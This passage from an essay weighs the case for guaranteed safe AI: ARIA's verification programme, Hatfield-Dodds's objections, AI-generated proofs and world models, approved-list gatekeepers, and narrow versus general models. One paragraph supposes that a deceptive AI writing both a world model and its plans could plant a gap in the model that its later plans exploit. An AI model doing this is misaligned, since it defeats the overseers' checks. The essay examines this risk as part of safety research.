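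An earlier US defence programme, HACMS, gives ARIA some reason to expect results. It used verified software in vehicles including a piloted helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA also argues that attacks made purely by sending data have a limited surface, which engineers can in principle describe completely. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical leaks from the hardware. It still wants a red team for the remaining attacks because the specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use.

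Results from the physical applications are much more limited. SAILS, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is working with industrial partners, but ARIA's account reports no deployed controller with a guarantee. *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a University of Oxford project to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries so that they help balance Britain's grid. It notes that grid operators cannot adopt the obvious technique, cooperation among many learning agents, because it lacks safety guarantees.

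ARIA's change of course is weak evidence about whether anyone can bound the errors of physical models. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and reports no failed attempt at modelling a grid. But the change removed the largest planned test of the idea outside software. The programme set out to model critical physical systems and now starts with software, where people build most of the environment themselves and can read its source code. It never planned a single model of the world. Its tools provide a common language for writing models, and ARIA wants its theory teams to soundly overapproximate "a wide range of application domains", each with its own model.

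### Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one tool among many but thinks that its advocates claim too much. The talk makes three objections:

1. Large neural networks are far too big for today's verification tools, and proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to what the network does.
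2. Verifying a system against a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that they spend the time studying the threats directly.
3. Verified software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by asking it repeatedly which action to take next.

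Ammann and Omohundro largely accept the first objection. Their proofs concern the world model and the proposed action, and don't restrict how the large network works. The network has to produce a solution with a proof, and a simple gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution can affect anything.

Omohundro replies to the second objection that every engineering discipline simplifies a complicated world. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended. Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find the weakness.

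Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but moving it can be worthwhile. A world model in plain mathematics can outlast many generations of AI systems, and engineers can test it without running any of them. This is an advantage over a network's hidden assumptions, but less of one over ordinary threat analysis, where people also write their assumptions down. The extra value of a formal model is that a computer can check every combination of the listed possibilities, which people do badly.

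The more serious disagreement is about whether useful overapproximations exist. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that they are feasible "risible" and the agenda "vaporware". Interval arithmetic, a basic way to compute guaranteed ranges, can produce ranges much wider than the true one. If x lies between 0 and 1, bounding x − x one operation at a time gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the input into ten pieces narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1, but splitting each of ten inputs this way produces ten billion cases.

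The safe distance between cars is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, since the assumed limits on braking are both plausible and tight enough for traffic to flow. But the example supports Hatfield-Dodds's narrower complaint that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of general-purpose AI to show that it is important. Ammann answers that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do, even if the AI system itself were unverified. That is a reasonable case for ARIA's new direction, though verified infrastructure would guarantee much less than the term "guaranteed safe AI" suggests.

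In a related objection, Dickson described the advocates as promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist, pointed out that a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that a 1% failure rate is no use against an adversary who looks for the failures, and that a proof with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as a proof with near certainty. Dickson is right about adversaries, but how much detail the model needs depends on the system. For the warehouse robot, keeping the probability of failure below 1% per year may need only good brake tests and a speed limit, while keeping it below one in a million would also require modelling rare equipment faults.

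*Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of proposals, includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet against this project, staking $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. To win, the co-author needs a verified design and at least three matching locks by the end of 2026, followed by credible but failed attempts by experts to pick one by the end of 2027. The experts may study the design in advance. Staking $10,000 to win $1,000 makes sense only for someone at least 91% confident of winning.

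A lock is a good test because it is a small closed system that still has to withstand clever people in the physical world. Engineers would have to model the metal, the manufacturing tolerances and every kind of tool, and define exactly what counts as picking. But if Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will be better evidence of how much effort people put in than of whether such a lock is possible.

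### AI-written models

Dickson also doubts that AI will make the approach workable in time. AI may well speed up proofs, but modelling the world and specifying what is safe are harder and must be done first. If that work requires a superintelligent system, AI could help only after the dangerous systems already exist.

The optimists' claims about proofs have held up well. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that success at verifying existing programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Since then, AI agents have produced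 the Lean-checked proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up.

No one has to trust the AI to benefit from this speed, because a small checker accepts or rejects the proof however the AI found it. The same applies to certificates for physical systems. For example, engineers can prove that a controller keeps a system out of a danger zone by finding a function that is negative where the system starts, positive throughout the danger zone and unable to rise past zero as the system moves. AI systems can search for such a function, which can be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

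But the checker tests the proof only against the model. If an AI system copies the trolley's rate of slowing from a manual but the warehouse floor is worn smooth, the trolley takes longer to stop than the proof allows, and the checker cannot detect the mistake.

Benchmarks of verified software share this limitation, since each task starts with a specification already written. Even in computing, where people built the systems themselves, chip makers usually describe what a processor does in hundreds of pages of prose, according to ARIA, with ambiguities that appear when two versions of a chip behave differently. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

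Ammann's earlier post argues that AI assistants can help with models too, by suggesting parts of a model or searching for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. AI has also written some models already. WorldCoder, for example, writes a program that predicts how an environment will respond and corrects it after wrong predictions. Its environments were simulated games and household tasks. These run on exact rules, so a correct program existed for it to find, whereas no such program exists for a worn floor.

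A fair test of AI-written physical models would work like a test of any other predictor. The AI system would write the model and its predicted ranges, and researchers would then collect new measurements to check them. If 3,000 new runs all stayed inside the ranges, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate would be 0.1% for those conditions. As with Ghosh's acceptance test, researchers would also have to report how useful the predictions were, which here means how wide the ranges were.

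Models and plans should also come from different sources. If one AI system writes the world model and proposes the actions, a single blind spot can affect both, and a deceptive system could leave a gap in the model that its later plans exploit. For this reason, Ammann wants people to keep writing the models, with AI assistance. This precaution is sensible, but it means the method can produce models only as fast as people can audit them.

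### Checking against an approved list

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control of AI systems is to build them to provably satisfy requirements set by people. One of their examples, about machines that synthesise DNA, has caused a lot of confusion.

Hatfield-Dodds took the proposal to mean that each machine must prove a sequence harmless to people before making it, and said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that this was never the idea, and that a biosafety board would decide which sequences to allow and a gatekeeper would compare each order with the approved list.

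An incomplete list of approved items is also safer than an incomplete list of known dangers, because it blocks anything nobody has considered. However, it blocks useful new work until the board has reviewed it, and if the board approves something harmful by mistake, the gatekeeper will let it through with a valid proof. The proof also doesn't cover what people do with approved material afterwards. Under this approach, a committee judges harm instead of a world model, which may be appropriate when the committee has better evidence than any model.

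The same approach would work in the warehouse. Managers could approve a set of routes in advance, and the gatekeeper would only have to confirm that the robot was on one of them. The gatekeeper would need to predict very little, but someone would have to approve new routes whenever the layout changed.

### Many narrow models or one general model

Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI can be general without a general world model. Each application would have its own narrow model, and the generality would come from a common workflow that produces such models with little effort for many domains.

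Using many narrow models fits the evidence on error bounds better than using a single general one. A narrow model can have a short list of inputs and a validity domain that a monitor can check, and people can read it in full. Its mistakes also tend to stay local. Suppose a company runs 100 sites, each with its own model that has an independent 1% chance of failing per year. It should expect one site failure a year. If all the sites instead share one model with the same 1% chance, the average is the same, but all 100 sites fail at once, about once a century. Narrow models have this advantage only if their mistakes are independent, and models written by the same AI system from the same textbooks may share many mistakes.

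Narrow models also miss interactions between their domains. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the example of a lockdown that changes electricity demand. An event in the epidemic model then makes the grid model's assumption of normal demand false. ARIA wants a common modelling language partly so that one model's outputs can feed another's assumptions, but somebody still has to notice the connection.

An AI agent that moves between tasks would also have to pick the right model for each one. A monitor can catch some wrong choices, since measurements from a wet loading dock will soon contradict a model of a dry aisle, but it will miss those whose consequences are delayed or unmeasured. Many tasks will have no verified model, so the agent must either decline them or act without a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds also expects that verified software cannot cover everything, and wants researchers to work out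 how to deal with the remaining risks.

The size of the remainder will probably depend on how much work each new model takes. A workflow that needs a team of experts for several months per site suits power grids and aircraft but not a delivery robot that visits 30 unfamiliar buildings a day. An AI system might draft a model of each building in minutes, but that would not shorten the time needed to measure the floors and check the draft against how people there move.
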